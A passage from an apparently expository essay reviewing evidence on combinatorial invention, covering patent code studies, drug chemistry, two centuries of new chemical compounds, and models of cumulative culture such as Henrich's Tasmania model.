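If components age with each new invention, as in the model by Solé and colleagues, faster search also makes them obsolete sooner. With exponential ageing, a thousandfold increase in search effort eventually produces a thousand times as many inventions a year, but that yearly number then stays constant. If components age with calendar time instead, the effect could be much larger, because a thousand times as many inventions would appear before the old ones became obsolete, and they would form a million times as many pairs.

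In the gold-rush model, a thousand times as many explorers would make a thousand times as many discoveries, but the percentage growth rate would stay the same. If each explorer instead worked a thousand times as fast, the growth rate would rise a thousandfold. Output that had been growing by 5% a year would then double about every five days. Growth that fast requires new explorers to arrive as quickly as discoveries attract them, which is impossible if each one needs years of training.

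## Evidence from patents, medicines and the history of inventions

Taalbi's Swedish record lists finished products, but not the components their makers combined. Researchers need a record of those components to find out whether inventions come from combining earlier ones. One approach is to examine famous cases. *Scientific Creativity* reports an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions in which every one could be described as a combination. This is weak evidence, because the same approach counts Einstein's special theory of relativity as a combination of ideas, and it is hard to think of anything that would not qualify. A better test uses a list of components that someone else drew up for another purpose, such as the technology codes of the US Patent Office.

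### Two centuries of patent codes

Examiners give every US patent at least one technology code, and add others as needed to describe what is new about the invention. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. There are about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, treated each code as a component and each patent as a combination of its codes, and followed both from 1790 to 2010.

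Of the patents in that period, 77% have two or more codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% now. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and different combinations of codes all grew exponentially at a similar pace. After that, new codes became much rarer, but the number of combinations kept growing at about the same pace as the number of patents. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination and 40% repeated an earlier one. Youn and colleagues conclude that combining existing technologies drives almost all invention.

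The slowdown in new codes is partly an artifact of how the Patent Office assigns them. When it creates a code, it also adds the code to every older patent that fits, so a component whose code was created in 1990 appears to date from 1880 if the earliest matching patent is from that year. By this count, inventors were already using about 150,000 of the codes by the late nineteenth century, which leaves only about 11,000 for everything later, from vacuum tubes to genetic engineering. Examiners may also have yet to create codes for some of the newest technologies.

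Inventors have used only a tiny share of the possible combinations. The 161,000 codes allow 13 billion pairs and about 700 trillion sets of three. The Patent Office had granted roughly eight million patents by 2010, so if 60% of them introduced a new combination, inventors had used about five million. Many of the unused combinations may be useless, as Akerlof objected with his example of chicken ice cream, and Youn and colleagues themselves mention espresso-making toothbrushes. The share that would work cannot be calculated from patents, because inventors rarely patent combinations that fail.

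Inventors clearly don't choose combinations at random. An earlier version of the paper, *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014), estimates that when there were 10,000 codes, inventors had used about 10,000 of a million possible combinations. A random choice would then have repeated an earlier combination about 1% of the time, far less than 40%. (The paper gives one in 10,000, because it squares the 1%.)

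Youn and colleagues also found that older codes do not appear on noticeably more patents than newer ones. This is only weak evidence that components lose their usefulness with age. More than half of all US patents date from 1980 or later, so a code from 1850 has had less than twice as many chances to appear as one from 1980.

### Are new combinations running out?

Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas reached a different result in 2013. According to Jones, they found that about half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three-quarters have done so in recent decades. They also found that new patents still use more than 80% of all technologies ever developed, so components probably don't become completely useless with age. However, the 80% figure would include a technology that inventors use once a decade as well as one they use every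 day.

Youn and colleagues may have missed such a rise because they fitted a straight line to cumulative totals, which can hide gradual changes. Much of the rise could come from examiners giving patents more codes, since a patent needs at least two codes to count as a combination. Only about half of nineteenth-century patents had two or more codes, so a 50% share means that nearly all of these were new combinations. Now 88% have two or more, so a 75% share means that about 85% of these are new combinations. If the two studies count codes in the same way, new combinations have become slightly less common among patents with at least two codes.

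Other studies found that the rate of new combinations has risen in some periods and fallen in others. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing modern invention*, digitized half a million pages of patent yearbooks and found a surge in new combinations between about 1920 and 1950. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between components since the 1950s.

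Clancy's result can be true even if most patents still contain a new combination. Suppose earlier patents have joined A with B, A with C, and B with C. A patent that joins all three is a new combination, but it contains no new pair. As examiners add more codes to each patent, the exact set of codes is more likely to be new even if inventors have stopped connecting unfamiliar technologies. Among patents with several codes, the share that stay within a single class was about 50% before 1930, fell to about 30% after the Second World War, and has risen back to about 50% since 1970, which is also consistent with Clancy's result.

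New connections matter because researchers learn from them which components work well together. In *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies* (Clancy, 2018), this learning makes further inventions feasible, while each invention uses up one of the best remaining ideas. Clancy compared the model with more than 80 years of patents, using 13,517 technology classes as components, and the results were consistent with both effects. If researchers make fewer new connections, they could run short of good ideas long before they have tried most of the possible combinations. This would not be visible in the rising flow of patents that Jones uses to test his model, because that flow includes both new connections and variations on old ones.

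### How strongly the parts interact

In *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson examined whether an invention's success depends on how strongly its components affect one another. They scored each patent subclass by dividing the number of other subclasses it had appeared with by the number of patents it had appeared on. A subclass that had appeared on 100 patents with 50 different partners would score 0.5, or 0.05 if it had only five partners. They took a low score as a sign that a component is hard to combine because it is sensitive to what surrounds it.

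They applied this measure to 17,264 patents granted in May and June 1990 and counted how often later patents cited them. Patents with an intermediate level of interdependence received the most citations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* explains that components that hardly affect one another are easy to combine but usually produce only small improvements. Strongly interdependent components usually fail to work together but occasionally produce a breakthrough.

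The inkjet printer was hard to develop because the ink's chemistry, the layout of the heating elements and the shape of the electrical signal all affected one another. IBM, Xerox and others spent millions of dollars without producing a reliable printer. Hewlett-Packard succeeded after its researchers studied how bubbles form in superheated liquids. The article describes work on patent citations which found that inventions guided by this kind of scientific understanding were, on average, about twice as important as those made by combining independent parts.

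If components are interdependent, additional research teams can't develop them separately, but they can still run many trials at once if the tests are cheap and accurate. Drug companies can test huge numbers of molecules on simple cells, but cells are a poor guide to how a drug will work in a patient, so companies often discover a failure only in expensive clinical trials.

The main weakness of Fleming and Sorenson's method is that it infers interdependence from past combinations. A component may have few partners because it is difficult to combine or because nobody has had a reason to combine it with others. Their finding differs from the result of McNerney and colleagues' model, in which more interdependence always slows improvement. The two are compatible because the model describes repeated changes to one design, whereas citations measure how useful an invention was to later inventors.

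### Medicines and their chemical groups

The components of drugs are easier to define than those of most inventions. Teng used software to divide patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, which are small clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs, 79% recombined known groups. These were made up of 35% that used only groups the company had used before and 44% that included at least one group that was new to the company but that another company had introduced. Another 13% contained a new group, and the remaining 8% presumably repeated known combinations. Companies that had already used many groups developed more drugs and relied more on the groups they had used before.

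The drugs with new groups were more valuable. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, patenting one with new groups raised the company's share price more, and later patents cited these drugs more often. The 13% therefore understates how much new components contribute.

Teng then built a growth model and fitted it to these data. If companies in the model can no longer recombine known groups, growth falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero. The fall to zero follows largely from an assumption that the groups companies discover are increasingly likely to exist already elsewhere. New groups therefore become rarer and cannot sustain growth alone. For the same reason, subsidies for new groups raise short-run growth the most but have no effect in the long run, while subsidies for recombination raise long-run growth.

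Teng's data cover only one type of medicine, which he chose partly because its molecules are relatively simple. The method leaves out biological drugs such as antibodies, and it counts a drug that treats a disease in a completely new way as a recombination if its chemical groups are familiar. Any record that starts with an empty list will also show new components becoming rarer as the list fills up.

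### Inventors spreading out

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone. In the nineteenth century, up to one in 20 US patents was involved in an "interference", a procedure the Patent Office used when inventors independently claimed the same invention. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* reports that the rate has since fallen by about 98%. That implies a current rate of fewer than about one in 1,000 patents.

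The paper also used language models to compare the claims of more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023, and found that the claims have become less similar to one another. If inventors were running out of combinations, we would expect more of them to arrive at similar inventions, so this is evidence that the range of possible inventions has grown faster than inventors have explored it.

The paper's explanation is that reaching the frontier of a field has become more expensive. In its model, inventors choose positions on a circle, where nearby positions represent similar ideas, and earn more if they have no close neighbors. The distance between inventors rises with the square root of the cost of entering a field. If that cost quadruples, inventors move twice as far apart. Each makes an improvement twice as large but spends four times as much on it, so a dollar of research buys half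 as much improvement.

Inventors also learn less from distant neighbors. If they learn nothing beyond a certain distance, and neighbors start a quarter of that distance apart, doubling the gap reduces the usable share of each neighbor's improvement by a third. Together, these two effects produce the paper's figure of roughly 40% of the decline in US research productivity.

That figure is less certain than the fall in collisions because it depends on the model and its calibration. It also cannot be separated neatly from the growing effort needed to learn a field, since that effort is what leads inventors to spread out in the model. The trend in similarity depends on how it is measured. Language-model comparisons show a large decline, while an older method based on word frequencies shows an equally large increase. The paper relies on the language models because they were better at recognizing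 known cases of identical inventions and matching human judgments.

### Innovations without a parts list

Patents cover only a short part of history. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 54,079 innovations, from the earliest tools to 1999, in English Wikipedia articles. They recorded the year, country, type of inventor and field of use for each one. The number of innovations rises sharply from the eighteenth century onward.

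Over the last three centuries, one or two countries at a time have produced half of all innovations with less than 10% of the world's people. This concentration is hard to explain with a model in which the number of existing components determines the rate of invention, because inventors in many other countries could read about the same components. Buera and colleagues attribute the rise of Britain and later the United States mainly to high research productivity at home. In their model, delays before inventors can build on foreign ideas account for about half of the differences in innovation between countries in the twentieth century. Ideas also spread much more strongly within a field than between fields, so inventors draw on only part of what exists.

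A count based on Wikipedia depends on what its editors consider worth an article. Buera and colleagues found no strong bias toward English-speaking countries when they compared their data with patents, but they could do this only for recent decades. Some dates are also doubtful. One example they use to check the data is a British high-pressure steam locomotive from 1836, although Richard Trevithick ran one in Wales in 1804. The greatest limitation for research on recombination is that the data do not include the components of each innovation.

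### Did the combination have to wait?

Patent codes identify components, but they cannot be used to calculate the longest chain. A patent on a heterodyne receiver might have codes for oscillators and mixers, which would record the receiver as a combination of two codes and omit the chain from amplifier to oscillator to mixer. Because the codes form a single list, every invention, from a pencil to a satellite navigation system, appears to be one step away from it. The codes also cover only what is new in a patent, so the receiver's patent might not have a code for the amplifier.

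Dates could help if they were reliable. If inventors combined two components within a year of the second one appearing, they may well have been waiting for it. If they took 50 years, something else must have delayed them, such as a lack of demand, a missing third component, or nobody having thought of the combination. But when the Patent Office backdates a code, a short delay can look like a long one.

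Citations link patents to earlier patents, so Koppl and colleagues could use them to count descendants. However, an inventor may cite an earlier patent as a rival or a source of inspiration without needing it as a component. Fortier-Dubois's map of historical technologies also includes links of this kind, such as the one from the revolver to the movie camera. To measure a serial constraint, researchers would need to know which earlier technologies each invention required.

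## Two centuries of new chemical compounds

Chemists record what each product was made from, information that patents usually lack. A published reaction is dated and lists its starting materials and product. Because a product can be a starting material for later reactions, these reports form a technology tree with most of its links filled in. The links don't prove that a compound could not have been made before its listed starting materials were available, since chemists can often make the same compound by several routes.

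In *Exploration of the chemical space and its three historical regimes* (2019), Eugenio Llanos, Guillermo Restrepo, Jürgen Jost and colleagues traced this record from 1800 to 2015. Chemical space is all compounds, known or possible, and the relations between them. The researchers used Reaxys, a commercial database that continues the printed handbooks of chemistry. According to SciPod's *Exploring the Vast History of Chemical Space* (2021), Reaxys then covered more than 16,400 journals, 21 million compounds and 43 million reactions. The study used only the single-step reactions from academic journals.

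The number of new compounds reported each year grew by about 4.4% a year, which doubles it every 16 years. Restrepo (2022), in *Chemical space*, gives the fitted curve, in which the number of new compounds in year t is

51.85 × e^(0.04324 × (t − 1800))

This gives 52 new compounds in 1800 and about 565,000 in 2015, roughly as many as chemists had reported in all the years up to 1941. (Some papers give the rate as 4.3%, which is the same growth expressed as a continuous rate.)

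Growth is steady only over long periods. A typical deviation puts a year's count 30% below the curve or 43% above it. The rate also depends on which compounds are counted. Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues, who studied only organic chemistry, found growth of 8.3% a year until 1900 and 4.4% afterwards. Restrepo attributes the difference to the many inorganic compounds that chemists reported in the nineteenth century, which Grzybowski's data leave out. The single rate before 1900 is therefore an average of faster growth in organic chemistry and slower growth in inorganic chemistry.

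### Three regimes

Llanos and colleagues divided the two centuries according to how much output changed from one year to the next.

| Regime | Years | New compounds per year, on the fitted curve | Variation from year to year | Typical new compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-organic | 1800–1860 | 52 to 690 | Highest | Carbon compounds, with the largest share of metal compounds |
| Organic | 1861–1980 | 720 to 124,000 | Much lower | Carbon and hydrogen, usually with nitrogen and oxygen |
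| Organometallic | 1981–2015 | 130,000 to 565,000 | Lowest | Still mostly organic, but more with platinum-group metals and silicon |

Year-to-year variation should decline somewhat as a field grows. If each discovery were an independent event, chance alone would change the total from one year to the next by about 20% at 52 compounds a year, about 5% at 690, and 0.2% at 565,000. But this decline would be gradual, whereas the actual variation fell abruptly around 1860 and again around 1980.

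The first drop coincided with structural theory, which describes how the atoms in a molecule are connected. The theory let chemists plan a synthesis instead of mixing substances to see what came out. The cause of the second drop is less clear. Restrepo suggests computers or better instruments, and *Self-reinforcing mechanisms driving the evolution of the chemical space* (Jost and Restrepo, 2023) describes it as a technological shift.

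Chemists were already synthesizing about half of all new compounds by 1828, and extracting the rest from plants, animals and minerals. Textbooks usually date the start of organic synthesis to that year, when Friedrich Wöhler made urea. The share made by synthesis reached about 90% around 1900 and is now about 95%.

Neither structural theory nor the shift of 1980 had a lasting effect on the growth rate. *To the Very Core of Chemistry* (2019), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences (MPI MiS), reports that each transition somewhat disturbed growth, which then returned to 4.4%.

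### The two world wars

Output fell sharply in both world wars. In the First World War it fell to the level of 37 years earlier, which on the fitted curve is about a fifth of the expected output. In the Second it fell to the level of 16 years earlier, which is half the expected output. Restrepo attributes the difference to geography. Before 1914, chemical research and industry were concentrated in and around Germany, and afterwards they spread to other countries, especially the United States.

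Output quickly returned to the old curve after each war. The years after the First World War had the fastest growth on record. To get from a fifth of the expected level back to the curve within ten years, for example, output would have to grow by about 23% a year.

An early analysis by the same group suggests much larger lasting losses. *News on the history of chemical reactions* (Restrepo, Llanos and colleagues, 2018) estimated that without the wars, chemists would have reported 3.2 million new compounds in 2015 instead of 967,000. This is hard to reconcile with a return to the old curve, which would leave annual output no lower than if there had been no war. The estimate would be too high if its assumed peacetime growth rate includes the rebounds.

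The recovery is consistent with output depending on either the number of chemists or the stock of known compounds. Suppose that annual output is proportional to the stock, and that a war stops all discovery for four years. The stock would survive the war, so when chemists returned to work, output would restart only 16% below the old curve. It would remain that far below permanently, but the gap would be hard to see because ordinary years deviate from the curve by a third.

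### A few favorite ingredients

Most reactions in the record combine two starting materials. Usually one is unfamiliar and the other comes from a small set that chemists know well, such as acetic anhydride, methyl iodide or formaldehyde. Llanos and colleagues call this the fixed-substrate approach and refer to the familiar materials as toolkit compounds. Acetic anhydride has been among the ten most used starting materials since 1880 and the most used since 1940.

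In *Exploring the Chemical Space*, Leal, Llanos and colleagues (2020) count more than 50 million reactions and 30 million compounds in Reaxys, including patents. If each reaction had two starting materials, the average compound would be used about three times. But the most popular starting materials have each taken part in about 70,000 reactions, while chemists rarely use a newly made compound in any further reaction.

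These totals also show how little of the adjacent possible chemists have tried. Thirty million compounds form 450 trillion pairs. Even if each of the 50 million published reactions had joined a different pair, they would cover only one pair in nine million. Chemists seldom publish failures, but even with a hundred failures for every success, they would have tried only about one pair in 90,000. A single pair can also form different products under different conditions. Amines and carboxylic acids, which chemists traditionally combine to make amides, can also form esters, ketones and other products. Yet chemists have carried out almost all reactions at ordinary pressure and room temperature.

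Chemists have good reasons for this habit. Toolkit compounds are easy to obtain, and knowing how one of the two ingredients behaves helps chemists predict the result. Relying on these compounds raises the chance of success but narrows the search.

Relying on a small toolkit also changes how fast the possibilities multiply. If chemists combine each of n compounds only with 100 toolkit compounds, there are about 100n pairs to try. With a constant success rate, growth is then exponential, without the singularity of the pairs-only TAP equation. Even with this restriction, 30 million compounds form about three billion pairs, and 50 million reactions would cover less than 2% of them. A shortage of combinations therefore cannot have held growth to 4.4%.

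Chemists also return to the same types of molecule. Since 1890, most new compounds have contained only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, and the rate at which chemists try new combinations of elements has slowed since 1980. Researchers at CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that catalogs compounds, studied molecular frameworks, which consist of a molecule's rings and the chains that link them. Restrepo reports that the chance of chemists using a framework again was proportional to how often they had used it before, much as in Pólya's urn. CAS nevertheless concluded that structural innovation was accelerating, which is possible because chemists can keep adding new frameworks while using a few old ones far more than the rest.

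### Known and possible compounds

The number of possible compounds depends on how large a molecule may be and which elements it may contain. *The (r)evolution of chemical space and molecular modeling* (Del Moral-Morales, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) reviews several collections and estimates.

| Set of compounds | Number |
|---|---|
| Compounds with published biological tests, in the ChEMBL database | 2.8 million |
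| Compounds that the supplier Enamine offers to make on request | 13.6 billion |
| Molecules of up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur and halogens, listed by computer | 166 billion |
| Possible molecules of up to 30 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur | more than 10⁶⁰ |
| Possible molecules lighter than 1,000 daltons, from a slightly longer list of elements | 10²⁰⁰ |

(The atom counts leave out hydrogen. A dalton is roughly the mass of one hydrogen atom.)

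The last figure is a rough guess by the chemist David Weininger. Only about one in 10²⁰ of these molecules might be stable, which would leave 10¹⁸⁰. Neither estimate takes into account whether a stable molecule is useful.

If growth continued along the fitted curve, chemists would need about another two centuries to report as many compounds as there are in the computer-made list of small molecules. They would need about 2,800 years to reach 10⁶⁰ compounds, and Restrepo calculates about 10,300 years for 10²⁰⁰. To reach 10²⁰⁰ by 2050, starting in 2022, they would have had to double the number of known compounds every 16 days instead of every 16 years. Restrepo estimates that the observable universe can store about 10¹²³ bits, which is too few to list that many compounds.

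### Has growth accelerated?

*Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026) puts the number of compounds in Reaxys at more than 250 million, compared with 30 million in 2020. Growth of 4.4% a year would have raised the total to only about 39 million. The sixfold difference is much more likely to come from changes in what the database includes than from a sudden burst of discovery since the study ended in 2015.

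The other figure comes from Del Moral-Morales and colleagues, who found that the number of new molecules in ChEMBL grew by an average of 11.6% a year between 1980 and 2024. They describe this as nearly triple the historical rate for all compounds. ChEMBL covers only molecules with biological test results, so the two rates measure different things. The figure is also an average of yearly percentage changes, which exaggerates growth when output fluctuates. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of one third averages about 8% a year, although output ends where it started. Del Moral-Morales and colleagues attribute surges in the database in 2007, 2020 and 2022 to automated testing, the pandemic and other causes. Neither figure is good evidence that the growth of new compounds has departed from its historical trend.

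### More chemists or better methods

The most obvious explanation for the steady rate is growth in the number of chemists. Restrepo cites several studies that found the profession grew exponentially. If 100 people were making new compounds in 1800 and their number grew by 4.4% a year, there would have been about 1.1 million in 2015, which is believable. Each would have reported about one new compound every two years, the same as in 1800. Bellina and colleagues found a similar pattern among inventors.

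Constant output per chemist would need explaining, because methods have improved enormously. In the first half of the twentieth century, tens of chemists took 40 years to work out the structure of strychnine. *Revolutions in Chemistry* notes that X-ray analysis might now do this within 24 hours. Newer compounds could be so much harder to make that they cancel out such gains, or chemists could be spending the time saved on other work, such as studying what their compounds do. If the number of chemists grew by less than 4.4% a year, output per chemist must have risen.

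Llanos and colleagues speculate that the steady rate comes from the structure of the reaction network. Restrepo (2024), in *Spaces of mathematical chemistry*, still treats the cause as an open question and names both the growing number of chemists and the way they connect compounds as candidates. Yearly counts of active chemists, matched to the compounds they reported, could help decide between them. The huge number of untried pairs favors the growing number of chemists, at least as the main cause, because more chemists could always find more reactions to run. But the number of chemists could not double every 16 years for long. In the example, it would pass 40 million by 2100.

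### Synthesis steps and new methods

The longest chain of reactions in chemistry is short compared with the total work of making all the compounds. Grzybowski and colleagues divided organic compounds into a core of common ingredients, a periphery that chemists can reach from the core in at most seven reactions, and some isolated islands. Reaction times tend to be simple fractions or multiples of a day, so seven reactions might take a few weeks, including purification. If enough chemists already had the core and knew all the methods, they could remake the millions of compounds in the periphery in seven rounds.

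Chemists took two centuries to make these compounds partly because they did not know how. Grzybowski's team found that the number of classes of organic reaction grew at most linearly between 1900 and 2016. Over the same period, the yearly output of new compounds rose about 150-fold on the fitted curve. Chemists therefore put much more effort into making compounds, but the rate at which they found new classes of reaction did not rise to match.

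This could mean that each new method can only be found after an earlier one, in which case more chemists would not help much. Or chemists may have had little reason to look for new methods while the old ones worked. The ten most popular classes consist mostly of long-established reactions, such as making an amide from an acid and an amine. One exception is a group that includes the Buchwald–Hartwig coupling, which dates from the 1990s, so a new method can still become popular quickly.

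Once a method exists, chemists can apply it to many compounds at the same time. *The six stages of the convergence of the periodic system* describes how, after 1925, they adapted known reactions of carbon to silicon and germanium, which are in the same group of the periodic table. But a new idea can take decades to change ordinary practice. Synthesis became the standard source of new compounds only around 1900, about 40 years after structural theory.

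Automation could greatly increase the number of reactions. Between 2015 and 2019, DARPA, the US defense research agency, funded work on computer-planned synthesis under its Make-It program, and chemists have since developed programming languages that let machines carry out written procedures. In a 2018 analysis, Restrepo's group estimated that there were roughly a million new reactions a year. At a thousand times that rate, laboratories would still need 450,000 years to try every pair of the 30 million compounds once, but they might run short of starting materials, especially metals, which chemists recycle poorly.

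Restrepo warns that programs trained on past syntheses will repeat chemists' habits. One remedy would be to rerun many known reactions under different conditions and record the failures as well as the successes. Covering a quarter of known compounds this way would take about 4.6 million syntheses, about as many as chemists would otherwise do in five years. With a thousand times the capacity, the work would take about two days.

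## Keeping what has been found: models of cumulative culture

A chemist today can look up a synthesis from 1880, but for most of human history a technique survived only as long as people who knew it taught it to others. Learners copy imperfectly, and experts sometimes die without a pupil, so a technology tree can lose branches. The TAP equation includes a loss rate, but losses hardly matter there once the stock of items has grown. They matter much more in models of cumulative culture, the skills and designs that people build up over generations until no one could have invented them alone.

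### Copying the best

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built an influential model to explain why Tasmanians came to have so few kinds of tool. People reached Tasmania on foot from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools seem to have disappeared gradually. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

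In the model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most end up worse than that expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The most common result is below the expert's skill by an amount a, the copying loss, and individual results vary around it with a spread b. Henrich assumes a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls off exponentially. The best of N results is then, on average, b(0.577 + ln N) above the most common one. From one generation to the next, the skill of the best person therefore changes by

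−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The average skill of the population changes at the same rate. It rises if the population is large enough to produce learners who make up for the copying loss, and falls otherwise.

If a skill's copying loss is seven times the spread (a/b = 7), only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the expert, and the break-even population is about 616. The table below shows the change in skill per generation for this skill, an easier one and a harder one.

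| Learners | Easier skill (a/b = 5) | a/b = 7 | Harder skill (a/b = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.2b | −1.8b | −2.8b |
| 1,000 | +2.5b | +0.5b | −0.5b |
| 4,000 | +3.9b | +1.9b | +0.9b |
| 1,000,000 | +9.4b | +7.4b | +6.4b |

If the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the hardest skill starts to decline and the other two improve more slowly. Henrich thinks this happened when Tasmania became an island. He estimates that 800 to 1,000 people there could have learned any one skill, and notes that simple stone tools improved slightly while more complex equipment disappeared.

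Making a population a thousand times larger adds only 6.9b per generation, whatever its original size. Going from 1,000 learners to a million makes the middle skill improve about 15 times as fast, but going from a million to a billion less than doubles the rate. The gain would be even smaller if results followed a normal distribution, which has a thinner tail than the Gumbel distribution. Going from 1,000 learners to a million would then add about 1.6 standard deviations per generation, compared with 5.4 for the Gumbel.

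### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its main example. They argue that bone points are the only type of artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If they are right, Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what the model predicts.

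Henrich's list of missing technologies is longer, but it includes items that Tasmanians may never have had. He argues that the cold climate cannot explain why these technologies were missing, because the people of Tierra del Fuego, which is further south, made bone-tipped arrows in a process with 14 steps and seven tools. This is a good argument against the climate explanation, but it does not show that population size was the cause. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied to the other criticisms but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

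The critics also doubt that everyone copies the best person. They cite studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents, and simulations in which population size makes no difference if people copy only their parents or only the most common behavior. Henrich and colleagues answer that the same studies show children first learning from their parents and later copying someone more successful.

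Henrich's original paper already included a version in which only a share p of learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents. Skill then changes p times as fast, and the break-even population stays the same. This version assumes that copying a parent involves no loss on average, which seems too generous. But even if children lost as much skill when copying their parents as they would when copying the expert, 6,160 learners would be enough to maintain the middle skill if one in ten copied the expert, because 616 learners would then be doing so. The reply is therefore convincing on this point, provided that some people learn from experts.

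The statistical evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible influence, such as environmental risk. Two of them found that larger populations had more complex technology, and the other six found no such link. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself reported a link with Ruttle and colleagues in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013). Among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had more kinds of tools for obtaining food, and more complex ones. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who could produce better tools even if Henrich's model were wrong.

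Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures, whereas N in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, which may include people in many neighboring groups. Henrich defined N this way in 2004, before the negative studies, but this definition makes the theory hard to test until researchers can measure who learns from whom. The expected effect is also small. Doubling the population raises the highest a/b it can sustain by only 0.69, for example from 7 to about 7.7, and a study of a few dozen societies could easily miss this.

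Recent publications have not settled the role of population size in cumulative culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science still says that it plays a key role. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) reviews laboratory studies in which knowledge built up more readily in larger groups and with teaching or language. But *The archaeology of climate change* (2025) notes that research on cumulative culture tends to focus on social and cognitive mechanisms and neglect practical measures of change in artifacts. The laboratory evidence makes it plausible that group size has an effect, but it can't show how much population size mattered in prehistory.

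### How long a skill lasts

Transmission fidelity is how accurately a skill or design passes from one person or generation to the next. Small improvements in it can make a skill last far longer. Suppose an expert in each generation teaches five pupils, and the skill dies out if none of them learns it. If each pupil has a 50% chance of learning it, the skill lasts 32 generations on average. If each has a 90% chance, it lasts 100,000 generations on average.

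Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared the effect of loss with that of different kinds of creativity. Their simulated group starts with two cultural traits out of ten that it can invent from scratch. At each event, one of four things happens:

- The group invents another of the ten basic traits.
- It combines two traits into a new one.
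- It modifies a trait, usually keeping the old version as well.
- It loses a trait, with less useful ones more likely to go.

The four probabilities add up to 1. Lewis and Laland tried 56 sets of probabilities and ran each one ten times for 5,000 events. They then measured the resulting cultures by the number, complexity and usefulness of their traits.

| Process | Share of the variation it explains on its own |
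|---|---|
| Loss | 75% |
| Combination | 30% |
| Modification | 10% |
| Invention from scratch | No significant effect |

In Lewis and Laland's model, traits accumulated only when at most half of the events were losses, and accumulation rose sharply when the loss rate fell from 50% to 40%. Lewis and Laland interpret this as a possible minimum level of fidelity for cumulative culture. However, the threshold falls at half because each event in the model adds or removes one trait, so the number of traits must shrink on average if more than half of the events are losses. The threshold is therefore not evidence of how accurately real people have to copy.

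The weak effect of invention also follows largely from the setup, because once the group has all ten basic traits, only combination and modification can add more. In one example, 40% of events were losses and 30% were combinations or modifications, and the number of traits leveled off. In another, losses stayed at 40% but combinations and modifications made up 50%, and the number of traits grew exponentially.

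The general importance of loss is better supported. When Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently, the four strongest effects all involved loss, alone or together with another process. But the simulation has no learners. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity because an earlier model showed that accurately copied traits last longer. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, which simulates the evolution of brain size and learning, includes fidelity directly and also has a threshold. If social learning was already widespread, fidelity had to exceed about 85% before large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions. If individuals mostly learned on their own at first, fidelity had to be nearly 100%.

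### Losing several tools at once

In Lewis and Laland's model, groups lose one trait at a time. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, link tools together, so that losing one can cause the loss of others. In their model, rare "lucky leaps" produce major new tools. Each major tool makes as many as 20 related tools useful, much as a fishing net creates a need for weights to sink it and suggests a similar net for catching land animals. Major tools can also combine with earlier ones.

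In one simulation, each of 100 people has a 0.2% chance of a lucky leap per time step, so the population makes about one every five steps. People find the tools related to a leap much faster, so the number of tools rises in bursts with quiet periods between them, as it sometimes seems to in the archaeological record. If new tools can be combined with old ones, later bursts are larger because there are more old tools, and average growth can become exponential.

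Losses can come in bursts too. If a population loses the sinker but still has nets, someone soon reinvents the sinker. If it loses the net, it also loses everything associated with nets, and can't recover them until another lucky leap. Tasmania may be an example, since Henrich notes that people probably used some of the lost bone tools to make cold-weather clothing. Losing an easily made tool could therefore have led them to lose a harder skill, although this would not explain why they stopped making the tool.

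A change of environment can sharply reduce the number of tools in a population of any size. In several of the simulations, each tool had a 10% chance of being useful in a second environment. Populations that had lived in one environment for a long time had mostly specialized tools and lost many of them when it changed. Frequent changes caused smaller losses, because most of the tools that accumulated worked in both environments.

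Population size matters far more here than in Henrich's model. Twice as many people make twice as many lucky leaps, and each tool is half as likely to disappear by chance because twice as many people know it. If lucky leaps are the only source of tools, doubling the population therefore quadruples the long-run number of tools. A population a thousand times larger would eventually have a million times as many tools, though it would take a thousand times as long to approach that level.

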